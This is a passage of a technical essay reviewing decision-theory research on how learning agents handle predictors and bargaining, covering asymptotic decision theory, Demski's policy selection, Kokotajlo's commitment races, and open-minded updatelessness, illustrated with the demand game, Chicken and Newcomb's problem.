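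DiGiovanni isn't especially excited about the search for better symmetric solutions, because he thinks players with an incentive to reject all of them are a more serious problem. But the choice of solution still matters between players who want to be fair. If the agent can use only $6, it can cite Nash and ask for an even split, while the other player can cite the ROSE value and ask for $7. An agent that uses graduated refusal will accept the demand for $7 about five times in seven, so the two players lose a combined $2.86 on average, even though neither was trying to take advantage of the other.

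## Checking the agent's own model of the game

A designer can build a refusal rule into an agent, but an agent might also decide to refuse on its own if it understood how other players respond to its policy. The proof-searching agent described earlier lacked this understanding because it could not prove that its policy affected the human's number.

Decision theorists have studied this failure mostly through Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both pays $1,000 more, but agents who take only the opaque box usually get $1,000,000.

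### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher described a version of the problem called "agent simulates predictor". Vladimir Slepnev, whom Soares and Fallenstein also credit with the demand game, formalized it. In it, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it completely. The predictor can't simulate the agent, so it reasons in general terms about how agents of this kind make decisions.

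Before choosing, the agent works out whether the opaque box is full. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without any simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The predictor is in much the same position as the human who writes 9.

In the formal version, both players are programs that search for proofs. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but considers only proofs up to a certain length. It fills the box if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, a weaker set of axioms about whole numbers, and searches for much longer. Like the proof-searching agent described earlier, it starts with the best payoff, here $1,001,000, and works down until it can prove that some act leads to the payoff it is considering.

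The agent searches long enough to retrace everything the predictor did. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the best result it can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it takes both again. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, so the predictor can turn this argument into a short proof that the agent takes both boxes.

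The result changes if the two programs swap axioms and the predictor does the longer search. The agent can't retrace that search, but it can now prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it does. It therefore proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, takes one box, and gets the money. The agent can prove how the prediction depends on its act, whereas in Slepnev's version it can prove only what the prediction is.

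Some people doubt that the problem makes sense. One commenter pointed out that such a powerful agent could run the predictor and then do the opposite of what it predicted, so it is odd to assume that the predictor is reliable from the first round. The agent would have to learn that the predictor is reliable, perhaps by meeting many predictors. Another commenter argued that if the agent has already made up its mind when it runs the simulation, its real choice came earlier, and we should ask what it should have decided then. An agent that fixed its policy early in its reasoning, before running the simulation, could take one box.

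### How asymptotic decision theory works

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) follows the suggestion that the agent should learn. It is a method for an agent that plays the same kind of game many times. One of its inventors dates it to late 2016.

The agent gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price serves as the probability. What a program will do is a mathematical fact, so an inductor can estimate what an opponent, and even the agent itself, will do.

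A simple agent could use these estimates to choose the act with the highest expected payoff. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that an agent never observes the results of acts it doesn't take. If it wrongly believes that choosing $10 over $5 would go badly, it will keep choosing the $5 and never find out that it was wrong. The usual remedy is to make the agent try each act in a few random rounds.

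This remedy fails in the game "agent simulates predictor", as Diffractor explains in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018). In Diffractor's version, the agent gets $1,000,000 multiplied by the market's probability that it will take one box, plus $1,000 if it takes both boxes. The market can't predict the random rounds, so taking one box in those rounds doesn't raise the payment. The agent learns that taking both always pays $1,000 more, and it ends up with $1,000 a round.

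ADT goes through the following steps in each round.

1. The agent starts with a finite list of models of the game. Each model has an open place for a policy and gives the payoff of any policy the agent inserts there.
2. The agent inserts itself into each model and compares the resulting payoff with the one it expects in the real game. It discards the model if the two differ by more than a small tolerance, which shrinks over time. This is the reality check.
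3. For each remaining model, it finds the available policy with the highest expected payoff.
4. It chooses the model whose best policy has the highest payoff of all, and plays that policy.

If *M*(π) is the payoff of policy π in model *M*, *U* is the real payoff and δ is the tolerance, the reality check requires

|E[*M*(agent)] − E[*U*]| < δ.

The agent is deliberately optimistic in the last step. If a model predicts better results than the agent gets by acting on it, the model becomes less likely to pass the next check. This correction works only if the list of models is finite. Diffractor gives the example of a button and an endless series of models. The first predicts one electric shock and then rewards forever, the second predicts two shocks and then rewards forever, and each later model adds another shock. If the button only ever gives shocks, there is always another model that predicts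 rewards after a few more, so the agent keeps pressing. A commenter suggested penalising the more complicated models.

ADT can solve the "agent simulates predictor" problem because it evaluates whole policies. In the right model, the inserted policy determines both what the agent takes and what the predictor expects. Always taking one box gets $1,000,000, since even a weak predictor can foresee a constant choice, while always taking both gets $1,000. Diffractor concludes that the agent will take one box if it learns to use this model.

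ADT also lets the agent test whether an opponent is rigid. Suppose the agent plays the demand game repeatedly against the same human, and can either always yield or refuse any demand above 5. In one model, the human writes 9 whatever the agent does, so yielding is best and pays $1. In another, the human learns the agent's policy and adjusts, so refusing pays $5. The agent picks the second model and refuses. If the human comes down to 5, the agent earns $4 more per game than it would by yielding. If the human keeps writing 9, the agent gets nothing instead of the expected $5, so the second model fails the check.

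However, once the agent goes back to yielding, the same model fits again, because it correctly predicts that the human writes 9 against an agent that yields. The agent may therefore accept the model again and go through another round of refusals that lower its payoff. The check only tests the model's predictions of how the human responds to the agent's current behavior, so a model that passes can still be wrong about how the human would respond to the policy the agent chooses using it.

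### Demski's objection

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* (2017) that this weakness makes two ADT agents crash into each other in Chicken. He considered three models of a game between them. The payoffs below are the same as in the earlier Chicken example.

| Model | The other driver | Payoff of always swerving | Payoff of always going straight |
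|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Follows the inserted policy too | 0 | −100 |
| Spoofer | Is an ADT agent that adapts to the inserted policy | −1 | 5 |
| Delusion | Is an ADT agent that believes it faces another ADT agent, whatever the inserted policy | 0 or −1 | 5 or −100 |

In the delusion model, the first figure applies if ADT agents swerve and the second if they go straight.

If the agent inserts itself into any of these models, the result is a game between two ADT agents, as in the real game. Demski therefore reasoned that all three pass the reality check, and that the agent picks the spoofer because it offers a payoff of 5. In the spoofer, a driver who always goes straight faces an opponent who learns to swerve. But the real opponent reasons in the same way, so each agent, as Demski puts it, thinks it moves first, and both go straight and lose 100.

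One explanation he considered is that ADT wrongly assumes it can get another player's results by copying that player's policy. If so, correcting this assumption would probably make ADT do worse with the predictor, because its success there depends on it. An agent with a more realistic view would see that taking both boxes pays more in this round, so it would take both and earn less as a result.

Demski preferred to blame the reality check. He suggested that the agent should test each model on the policy it will finally choose, instead of on itself. In the spoofer, always going straight pays 5, but an agent that does so against its twin gets −100, so the model fails. A commenter proposed combining the new test with the old one, so that for the chosen policy π, the following three quantities should roughly agree:

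E[*M*(π)] = E[*M*(agent)] = E[*U*].

The commenter thought this was necessary for a reasonable model but perhaps not sufficient. Demski said he had not worked out much about the stricter check but suspected it might turn ADT into something like the ordinary agent that learns to take both boxes.

In the demand game between two ADT agents, the spoofer would recommend writing 9, because an opponent who adapts would write 1. Both agents would write 9 and get nothing.

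### Does the agent keep crashing?

Researchers set ADT aside for a while, partly because they believed two ADT agents would crash into each other. In the 2018 write-up, Diffractor argued that this was a mistake. Suppose two ADT agents settle on always going straight, so they crash in every round. If the agent inserts itself into the spoofer, the other driver swerves because it sees a player who always goes straight. The model therefore predicts a payoff of 5 while the agent actually gets −100, and it eventually fails the check. The remaining models recommend swerving against an opponent who always goes straight or copies the agent, so the agents can't settle on going straight.

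Diffractor traced the mistake to using one name for two different agents. The opponent in the spoofer has only one model, in which it faces the inserted policy, whereas the real opponent is choosing between all three. But the rebuttal concerns the long run. It gives no limit on how many crashes the agents need before they discard the spoofer, and with these payoffs each crash means a loss of 100.

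A commenter replied that a better spoofer would survive any number of crashes. Suppose the opponent in the model is an ADT agent that knows exactly which program it faces. If the agent inserts itself into the model, the model is provably the same as the real game, crashes included, so it passes the check. If the agent inserts a simple program that always goes straight, the opponent recognises the program and swerves, so the agent still expects a payoff of 5 from going straight. The commenter said Diffractor had treated two programs as interchangeable because they make the same moves, although an opponent can treat them differently.

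Diffractor answered that the original paper on ADT had a continuity condition, which requires models to give nearly the same payoff to programs that behave almost identically. The commenter agreed that this would exclude the new spoofer, so whether ADT crashes may depend on whether it allows models that violate the condition. But the condition also excludes some realistic opponents, such as a player who yields to a natural rock marked 9 but refuses an agent that made itself demand 9. That player responds to where a demand came from, and so gives different payoffs to identical behaviour.

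### A case in which Diffractor's agent does badly

Diffractor found another problem in a milder version of Chicken. Swerving always scores 0.8, going straight scores 1 if the other driver swerves, and a crash scores 0. The agent can swerve, go straight, or swerve with 90 per cent probability. It has the copy model and the delusion model, and its opponent is really an identical agent.

| Policy | Copy model | Delusion model, if the other driver swerves 90% of the time | Delusion model, if the other driver swerves 81% of the time |
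|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Swerve 90% of the time | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.801 |
| Always go straight | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

If the agent always uses the copy model, it and its opponent will each swerve 90 per cent of the time. But going straight then has a payoff of 0.90 under the delusion model, so the agent switches to that model. If it uses the delusion model too often, its opponent swerves less and going straight looks worse, so the agent switches back. The two models give the same payoff, 0.81, when the agent uses the copy model 90 per cent of the time and the delusion model 10 per cent.

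The two agents are identical, so they use the delusion model in the same rounds and crash every time they do. Their average payoff is 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729, while either would get 0.80 by always swerving. Both models still pass the reality check because they correctly predict the agent's own average payoff. Diffractor was moderately sure that this was the only stable result but had no proof.

The example is relevant to a conjecture that Diffractor made after finding an error in the original paper. The paper claimed to prove that choosing the best policy in a given model does at least as well in the long run as any policy on the list. In Diffractor's simple counterexample, a player gets 1 for matching the move of an opponent who chooses between two moves with the same probabilities as the player. Always making the same move gets 1, whichever move it is, so the two policies look equally good,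 but the paper's method mixes them half and half and gets 0.5 on average.

Diffractor's own version of the method has another weakness, which shows up against a predictor that puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects this particular agent not to take. The agent switches unpredictably between the boxes and gets almost nothing, while someone who always takes the same box averages about $500. Diffractor tried to exclude such cases by requiring models to be "regret-free", meaning that the agent wouldn't have done better by optimising for some other model. Diffractor conjectured that if every model on the list is regret-free, ADT will in the long run do as well as an agent that plays the best policy of any model that keeps passing the check.

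In September 2018 Diffractor called this conjecture open, because it wasn't clear whether one of the models in the Chicken example was regret-free. A month later, in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, Diffractor reported that Chicken was a counterexample.

### The amended check

The post's title refers to two theories of how to evaluate an act. Causal decision theory (CDT) considers what the act would bring about, while evidential decision theory (EDT) considers what the agent should expect on learning that it has done the act. In the Chicken example, the delusion model gives 0.81 for inserting a driver who always goes straight. But if the agent inserts itself and assumes that it is using this model, then its twin is using it too, and they crash. Diffractor proposed discarding models in which these two values differ.

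A direct comparison would be unreliable, because the second value is conditional on the agent choosing the model. If the agent rarely chooses it, there is little evidence about what would happen if it did. A wealthy trader in the logical inductor's market could bet that a certain model would lead to terrible results. The agent would then avoid that model, so the bets would never settle, and the trader could go on making them forever without losing money.

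Diffractor therefore multiplies the difference by the probability that the agent chooses the model. If π is the policy that *M* recommends, the extra check requires

P(agent chooses *M*) × |E[*M*(π)] − E[*M*(agent) given that it chooses *M*]| < ε,

where ε is another shrinking tolerance. In the Chicken example, the left side for the delusion model is 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.081. With ε at 0.01, the agent could use that model in only about one round in ninety, and the limit tightens as ε falls. The copy model passes, so the agent gets close to 0.81.

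A similar change makes the original reality check stricter. The agent now compares each model with reality separately for each choice it is likely to make, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel in the average.

With both changes, Diffractor proved a version of the conjecture. Suppose the list contains a model of the true game that passes both checks, and the agent's estimates of its payoffs and of what the best policy in that model would earn become accurate on average. Then the agent's average shortfall per round, compared with playing that best policy, falls to zero as the number of rounds grows.

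The theorem still assumes a finite list, and the agent has no general guarantee that the true model will pass. Diffractor wanted to let the list grow over time until it included every sufficiently well-behaved game, but said the lack of this guarantee was the largest obstacle. The tolerance has to shrink slowly enough not to exclude the true model, and Diffractor thought the required rate might be too slow for any program to compute.

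A commenter on the post knew of no example in which the amended agent did better than the ordinary one. The ordinary agent's estimates can serve as a model that always passes both checks, and no other model that passes can offer more. The commenter also noted that the theorem compares the agent with one that plays the best policy in the true model, and that such an agent may itself take both boxes when the predictor can't foresee its random trials.

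The Newcomb payoffs show how this could happen. Let *p* be the market's probability that the agent takes one box. Suppose in one model the prediction depends on the inserted policy, so always taking one box pays $1,000,000. In a second model, the prediction is about the real agent, whatever policy the agent inserts, so taking both pays $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. Both models pass the original check, and the agent prefers the second only if *p* is above 0.999. It therefore takes one box about 999 times in 1,000 and does very well.

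The amended check has the opposite effect. When the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000*p*, or $999,000, which is $1,000 less than the first model predicts. Once ε is small enough, the agent discards that model. The second model is right about what the agent gets when it takes both boxes, so it passes. The agent then takes both boxes more and more often, *p* falls, and the agent ends up with little more than $1,000 a round. On these assumptions, Demski was right to worry that a check strict enough to prevent crashes in Chicken would stop the agent from succeeding with the predictor.

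### Later results

The same difficulty arises with other learning methods. Oesterheld, Skalse and their co-authors proved in 2021 that certain reinforcement learners, which estimate the value of each act from the rewards they receive, can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if every act it chooses is optimal given that the agent has that policy. These learners can't converge to always taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because that policy isn't ratifiable: when the predictor expects an agent to take one box, the agent would gain another $1,000 by taking both.

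In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) developed a related approach in which agents keep testing hypotheses about which choices bring high rewards, and follow those that deliver the rewards they predicted. When such agents play each other, many outcomes can be stable, roughly including any that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. In the demand game, these include a split of 9 and 1 as well as 5 and 5, so this kind of learning doesn't by itself ensure a fair split.

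Diffractor later worked on infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. *New Paper Infra Bayesian Decision Estimation Theory* announced a paper on it with Diffractor as first author. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested such agents on Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the agent's policy. The opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the other box adds $1. If the agent takes one box with probability *p* and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor expects one box with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Raising *p* from 0 to 1 therefore adds 10(2α − 1) dollars to the opaque box's expected contents but gives up the other box's $1, which is worthwhile if α is above 0.55.

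The infra-Bayesian agents found the best policy, but they had full information about the rewards. They didn't have to discover how the prediction depended on their policy, the task that makes choosing a model so hard for ADT. Preparing for the worst also has a drawback in a single demand game. If the agent's hypotheses include a player who always writes 9, yielding to a 9 guarantees $1 and refusing guarantees nothing, so a purely cautious agent will yield.

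## How long to think before fixing a policy

ADT tries to learn which model of the game is right, and the checks that stop it from crashing in Chicken may also stop it from doing well against a predictor. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposed that an agent instead choose its policy after it has thought enough to understand the game but before it has worked out what the other player will do.

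His agent also gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, and these improve the longer it runs the inductor. In its *n*th decision, the agent goes through these steps.

1. It runs the inductor for a short time, *f*(*n*), where *f* grows much more slowly than *n*.
2. Using the beliefs it has at that point, it estimates how well each available policy would do and picks the best.
3. It runs the inductor for the full time *n*.
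4. It gives the later beliefs to the policy it picked, and the policy outputs an act.

A policy here is a program, often a very simple one. One program picks the act with the highest payoff according to the agent's later estimates, so the agent can still choose to give best responses. Another writes 5 whenever the agent later predicts that the other player's number will be above 5.

Suppose the human in the demand game thinks about the agent for long enough to follow its choice of policy, but not the rest of its reasoning. At time *f*(*n*) the agent doesn't know the human's number, but it expects that number to depend on which policy it picks. It expects $1 from always giving the best response, since the human would write 9, and $5 from refusing any demand above 5. It therefore picks refusal. Under this policy, the agent would write 5 even if it later worked out that the human had written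 9. The human foresees this and writes 5.

If the agent had thought longer before choosing a policy, it would first have worked out that the human's number was 9. It would then have expected to face that number whichever policy it chose, so yielding would have looked best.

The agent learns what each policy leads to by trying some at random. The ordinary learner described earlier also experimented, but nobody could predict its experiments, so it never learned what happens when others expect it to take one box. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* builds on an earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*, which solves this by using experiments that can't be predicted from the agent's early beliefs but can be predicted by a player who thinks for as long as *n*. If the agent is about to try refusing, that player knows and asks for less, so the agent learns that it gets a better deal when others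 expect it to refuse.

A comment on that post considers whether an agent that searches for proofs could use the same trick. The agent would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, yet late enough to have checked that the predictor makes no mistakes. The comment concludes that a search length meeting both conditions is very unlikely to exist. A logical inductor can learn to trust a predictor without checking its proofs, so it probably does have a suitable time to decide.

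### What an early choice gets wrong

The agent's early belief that the human's number depends on its policy may be false, for example because the human relies on hearsay. In that case, the refusing policy gets nothing. Demski's method doesn't distinguish rigid from flexible opponents. The agent has to choose before it learns which kind it faces, so its choice depends on how common it believes each kind to be.

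Those beliefs can be very inaccurate. In Chicken with the earlier payoffs, for example, an agent that has thought only for a moment might believe that 2 per cent of drivers are fixed and the rest informed, when in fact 30 per cent are fixed.

| Policy | What the agent expects | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | −1 |
| Never swerve | 2.90 | −26.50 |
| Graduated refusal | 1.88 | 0.21 |

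The agent chooses never to swerve, which turns out to be by far the worst policy. Graduated refusal looked slightly less attractive but would have done well with either share of fixed drivers. A policy is safer to fix early when its results depend less on the exact mix of opponents. In the demand game, graduated refusal beats yielding whenever fewer than nine in ten opponents are fixed, and an agent may not need to think for long to be fairly sure that the share is below that.

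Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" and says it offers no principled way to choose *f*. The agent should choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible and before it learns the facts it would be better off not reacting to, but the theory includes no rule for finding that time. With a slower *f*, the agent chooses its policy using fewer facts but takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies.

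Suppose beliefs become sensible after 1,000 steps of thought. If *f*(*n*) is the square root of *n*, the agent chooses sensible policies once *n* reaches a million. If *f*(*n*) is the logarithm of *n* to base 2, it doesn't do so until *n* reaches 2 to the power of 1,000, a number with 302 digits. But the square root may grow too fast. When *n* is a million, an agent that uses it will already have worked out any human's number if it can retrace that person's reasoning in 500 steps.

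One commenter suggested adding stages, so that a very early reasoner decides how a slightly later one should choose the policy, and so on. A researcher who had tried something similar replied that this protects the agent better from harmful knowledge, but also gives power to an even more ignorant reasoner at the start. Someone else asked whether the agent could look for such games at the very beginning and decide what to do immediately. Demski replied that the agent's first beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise them.

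Demski would have been surprised if there were a principled rule for choosing *f*, but also if there were nothing formal to say about the choice. He was curious about games between two agents using policy selection, and expected the results to change greatly if the agents used different functions.

### The race to commit

If choosing early gives an agent an advantage, other agents can seek the same advantage. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes what might follow among agents that choose acts only by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. For example, the origin of a demand gives such an agent no reason to refuse it.

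1. Once an agent learns that another has committed to a demand, yielding is usually its best response.
2. An agent therefore gains if others learn of its commitment before they make their own.
3. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns what the others have done.
4. The earlier an agent commits, the less it knows about the game and about the other players.
5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make commitments that can't all be met.

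Which agent commits "before" the other depends on how much each has worked out about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that commits on Friday can still come first if the other player, reasoning on Monday, predicts the commitment and adjusts to it. An agent may therefore want to stop thinking, because if it continues, it might discover a commitment by the other player that it would then have to respect.

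Kokotajlo describes two artificial agents that each resolve to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Although each meant only to protect itself, they end up in an all-out war when they meet many years later.

This could happen in the earlier case, where one player can use only $6. If that player insists on the $5 it gets under the Nash solution and the other insists on the $6.25 it gets under Kalai-Smorodinsky, their demands add up to $11.25. An agent using graduated refusal would accept the demand for $6.25 a little under four times in five, but agents that have committed to punishing bullies must fight every time.

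The temptation to commit first depends on how much players lose when two commitments clash. Suppose a share *c* of players commit to demanding $9 without looking, and get nothing when they meet each other. The others wait, yield to anyone who has committed, and split the money evenly among themselves. Committing then pays 9(1 − *c*) on average and waiting pays *c* + 5(1 − *c*), so committing is better until *c* reaches 0.8. If players keep switching to whatever pays more, four fifths of them will end up committing. Deals will then fail in 64 per cent of games, and everyone will average $1.80 instead of the $5 they would get if they all waited.

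In Chicken, if drivers who wait toss a coin with each other, committing stops being worthwhile once about 3 per cent of drivers commit. The average payoff is then 1.91, close to the 2 that everyone would get if nobody committed. Fear of a crash restrains the race to commit, but only if drivers know how many others have committed. A driver who commits in the belief that 1 per cent of drivers do so expects almost 4 points, but averages −16 if the share is really 20 per cent.

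One objection is that capable agents would see such a clash coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others, so they may commit before they are wise enough to see the danger. Another objection is that people rarely fight destructive battles over threats. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program can be altered to make a commitment permanent. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but fortunately couldn't commit to it.

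In later comments Kokotajlo was more hopeful, though he still treated the problem as one of his main priorities. He suspected that no simple decision procedure would do well among many different agents that can learn about each other, and that some people might handle this better than any standard theory. He suggested that an agent could refuse to do anything it recognises as letting itself be exploited. It could also study bargaining in general before thinking about what hostile agents might commit to, so that what it thinks about matters more than how long it thinks. In the demand game, for instance, it could work out that 5 is a sensible limit without ever simulating the human.

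A commenter objected, as DiGiovanni does to fair demands, that the other side may not give a best response to such a rule. Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, but agreed that others might still harm it. He added that the temptation to bully depends on the other agents. Bullying works if most of them give in whenever doing so benefits them at the moment, but a bully gets into a lot of fights if many have learned to resist.

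Another commenter was less optimistic, noting that people often give in to threats and governments negotiate with terrorists. Kokotajlo replied that society mostly functions anyway. For example, most people would pay to free a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. This offers some reassurance for agents who live under a government, but the players in the demand game have no government to suppress threats.

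### When both players are updateless

Demski reached a similar conclusion in 2019 while considering what updateless decision theory lacked. An updateless agent does well against opponents who learn its policy and adjust, because it has in effect decided before them. But when two updateless agents meet, each wants to choose a policy that the other will take into account, and also to know how the other will react. Neither can find out without giving up the advantage of deciding first.

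Demski compared this to coordinating by writing decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Each agent has to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing an act, but it has less time to do so and must choose in a way simple enough for the other to predict. He called the result a race to make the most uninformed decision.

An updateless agent can coordinate with itself because its choices in different situations all follow from the same initial beliefs. Two agents have no such common starting point. If each sets aside what it has learned and asks what would have been fair from a position of ignorance, they may imagine different positions. Demski suspected that agents have to learn which equilibrium they are in, from experience or by imagining many rounds of play. But repeated play allows a very large number of equilibria, some bad for everyone. He still thought it wise to be updateless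 about ordinary observations, but no longer about facts that an agent works out by reasoning.

One reader replied that no player can be best against all others. In the demand game, for instance, writing 5 is best against players who insist on 5, but writing 1 is best against players who insist on 9. Demski agreed that this might be true, but still wanted a theory that treats other agents as ordinary parts of the world and explains how a player should reason about them.

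### Commitments that expire

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches theories of learning agents, discussed the problem with Demski in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy thought that decision theorists go wrong by assuming that an agent already knows how a predictor behaves, when a real agent has to learn this. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box because doing so earns it more money.

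Learning is harder in a case called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, they give the agent $1,000, but only if they predict that it would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth $450 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $100. An agent can't learn from experience how its behaviour after heads affects what happens after tails, because it never sees both results of one toss. Kosoy suggested letting the agent commit beforehand, so that it can compare what happens with and without the commitment.

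Demski worried that the agent would make stupid commitments before it knew enough, and "screw itself up forever". Kosoy replied that commitments have to expire after a finite time. In the demand game, an agent that commits to refusing for 100 games loses at most $100 if all its opponents turn out to be rigid. Demski thought expiring commitments would usually work, but not in games where agents race to commit. Opponents who know when a commitment expires can also wait it out.

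The agent still has to decide how long its commitments should last. Kosoy thought it might choose any finite limit as it went along. Demski added that it could name a date on which it would name the limit, or use more elaborate schemes like it. He still wanted a notion of rationality that explained how to choose *f*, because an *f* that grows too slowly makes the agent worse off. He wouldn't have minded leaving the choice open if a longer limit were always better.

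He also suggested that an agent could learn when to decide early. It would first spend some of its thinking time practising on small, randomly chosen games, some of which reward players for being predictable. If it noticed this pattern before working out the human's number, it could settle on refusing; otherwise it would have to yield. Kosoy found this reasonable and described a version in which the agent learns that the other player will cooperate if the agent also cooperates and runs only programs that the other player has enough computing power to follow.

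Kosoy doubted, though, that an agent should care about very weak predictors. Kosoy had joked about a "predictor" that is one line of code that always defects, with a note that it defects only because it knows you will. An equivalent program for the demand game would always write 9, with a note that it does so because you will yield. This program is rigid by the definition used earlier, whatever the note says. An agent that fixes its policy after very little thought might believe the note and refuse.

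### Whether more thinking has to be a risk

Martín Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that agents can't escape this difficulty. If an agent lets its act depend on what the other player does, it can avoid a clash, but the other player can exploit the dependence. If it doesn't, it keeps its bargaining power but risks a clash. Partly updateless agents react to some facts and ignore others, but no degree of updatelessness is best against all opponents.

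An agent can't avoid the choice by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on everything it has learned, other players can exploit this dependence too, and if it doesn't, the agent has decided in ignorance.

Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't have to avoid information. They react to it as their past selves would have wanted, so learning something can't harm them unless somebody punishes them for knowing it. Soto agreed that calling them scared of information was a caricature. An agent can learn that the human has written 9 and still write 5. But it has to decide beforehand which facts should affect its acts, and agents that start with different beliefs will decide differently. Two of them may then adopt policies that clash, even though each chose the policy that looked best to it.

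Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would settle the matter. It makes some tasks easier, such as beating a human at the board game Go, but it doesn't help you beat an exact copy of yourself, because the copy improves too. Smarter agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. Soto thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent agents would arrive at the same degree of updatelessness.

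One commenter proposed that agents update on everything they learn by reasoning but stay updateless about what they observe, so that they never have a reason to avoid thinking. But the agent in the demand game learns of the 9 by simulating the human, which counts as reasoning, so under this proposal it would write 1. The commenter accepted that such agents would lose some value, but thought they could sometimes make up for it with explicit commitments. Soto replied that other agents might not be willing to give up the same advantage.

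Another commenter thought that designers should always be able to build software that is never worse off for having thought more. In Chicken, such a program would first try to agree on a coin toss. If it discovered that the other driver had committed to going straight, it would use graduated refusal instead of simply swerving. Knowing about the commitment then doesn't harm the program, and other agents have good reason to learn about the program because it treats them best when they cooperate.

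Soto replied that only a completely updateless agent could be sure of never regretting information, and that such an agent is stuck with whatever it believed at the start. He also asked why a driver should sometimes go straight after learning that the other one certainly will. The other driver might also be committed to punishing standards of fairness that differ from its own. Even looking for a cooperative agreement means thinking about the other player, and an agent that fears losing a race may not want to do that. Soto accepted that agents would reach such agreements if they all started out confident enough that looking was safe.

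The commenter is right about an agent that has already adopted graduated refusal. In the demand game, it can simulate the human for as long as it likes, because its reply depends only on the size of the demand. But the agent first had to adopt the rule and decide what share is fair. This takes little thought in a symmetric game. When the players disagree about what is fair, as in Kokotajlo's example, the agent has to either take a position before it knows the other player's or let the other's position influence its own.

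### Letting a policy change

An agent might reduce the risk of deciding early by allowing itself some revisions. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that choose a policy without having thought of every possibility. A closed-minded agent keeps its policy when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best with that probability.

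This differs from ordinary updating. Suppose the agent has been refusing every demand above 5, has never considered that some players might be fixed, and then sees a 9. If all flexible players know its policy, only a fixed player would write 9. An agent that updated on the 9 would conclude that it faced a fixed player and take the dollar. An open-minded agent instead asks how common fixed players are among all the opponents it could have met. If one in ten is fixed, refusing pays $4.50 on average and yielding pays $1, so it still refuses. It changes its policy only if it concludes that it should have expected more than 80 per cent of players to be fixed.

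*Open-minded updatelessness* gives the example of a version of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor who moves first but foresees her policy. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 in a crash. At first she assumes that the predictor always plays a best response, so she plans to go straight whatever happens. When she sees the predictor go straight, it occurs to her that some predictors might be "crazy" and go straight against everyone.

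Let *p* be the probability she thinks she should have assigned to crazy predictors. Always going straight is worth −10*p*, while swerving whenever the predictor goes straight is worth −1, so she should now swerve if *p* is above one tenth. If she treats both types as equally likely, she expects −5 from keeping her policy and −1 from changing it, so she changes it.

An ordinary predictor can exploit this. It foresees that if it goes straight, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it goes straight. Alice then gets −1, while a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a cautious version of open-mindedness, in which the agent doesn't change its policy if the change would let others exploit it. The cautious Alice keeps going straight, even though, given her revised beliefs, she expects to get −5. They show that an agent can't always both follow the policy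 it now thinks would have been best and avoid this kind of exploitation.

They prefer the version that others can exploit, and the numbers in the example support this choice. The cautious Alice risks losing 10 points to crazy predictors to avoid losing 1 to ordinary ones. In the demand game, exploitation is harder, because the exploiter must persuade the agent that it should have expected four fifths of all opponents to be fixed. In both games, much depends on how the agent assigns probabilities to ideas it has only just had. If Alice treated every new possibility as equally likely, opponents could change her policy far too easily.

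An open-minded agent may also have reason to close its mind. Macé and colleagues mention that other players may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. The race to commit can then start again, with agents competing to close their minds first. In the comments on Soto's post, a defender of open-mindedness replied that an agent that knows of a specific danger like this can take it into account, and may then stop revising, but otherwise has no good reason to assume that such a danger exists.

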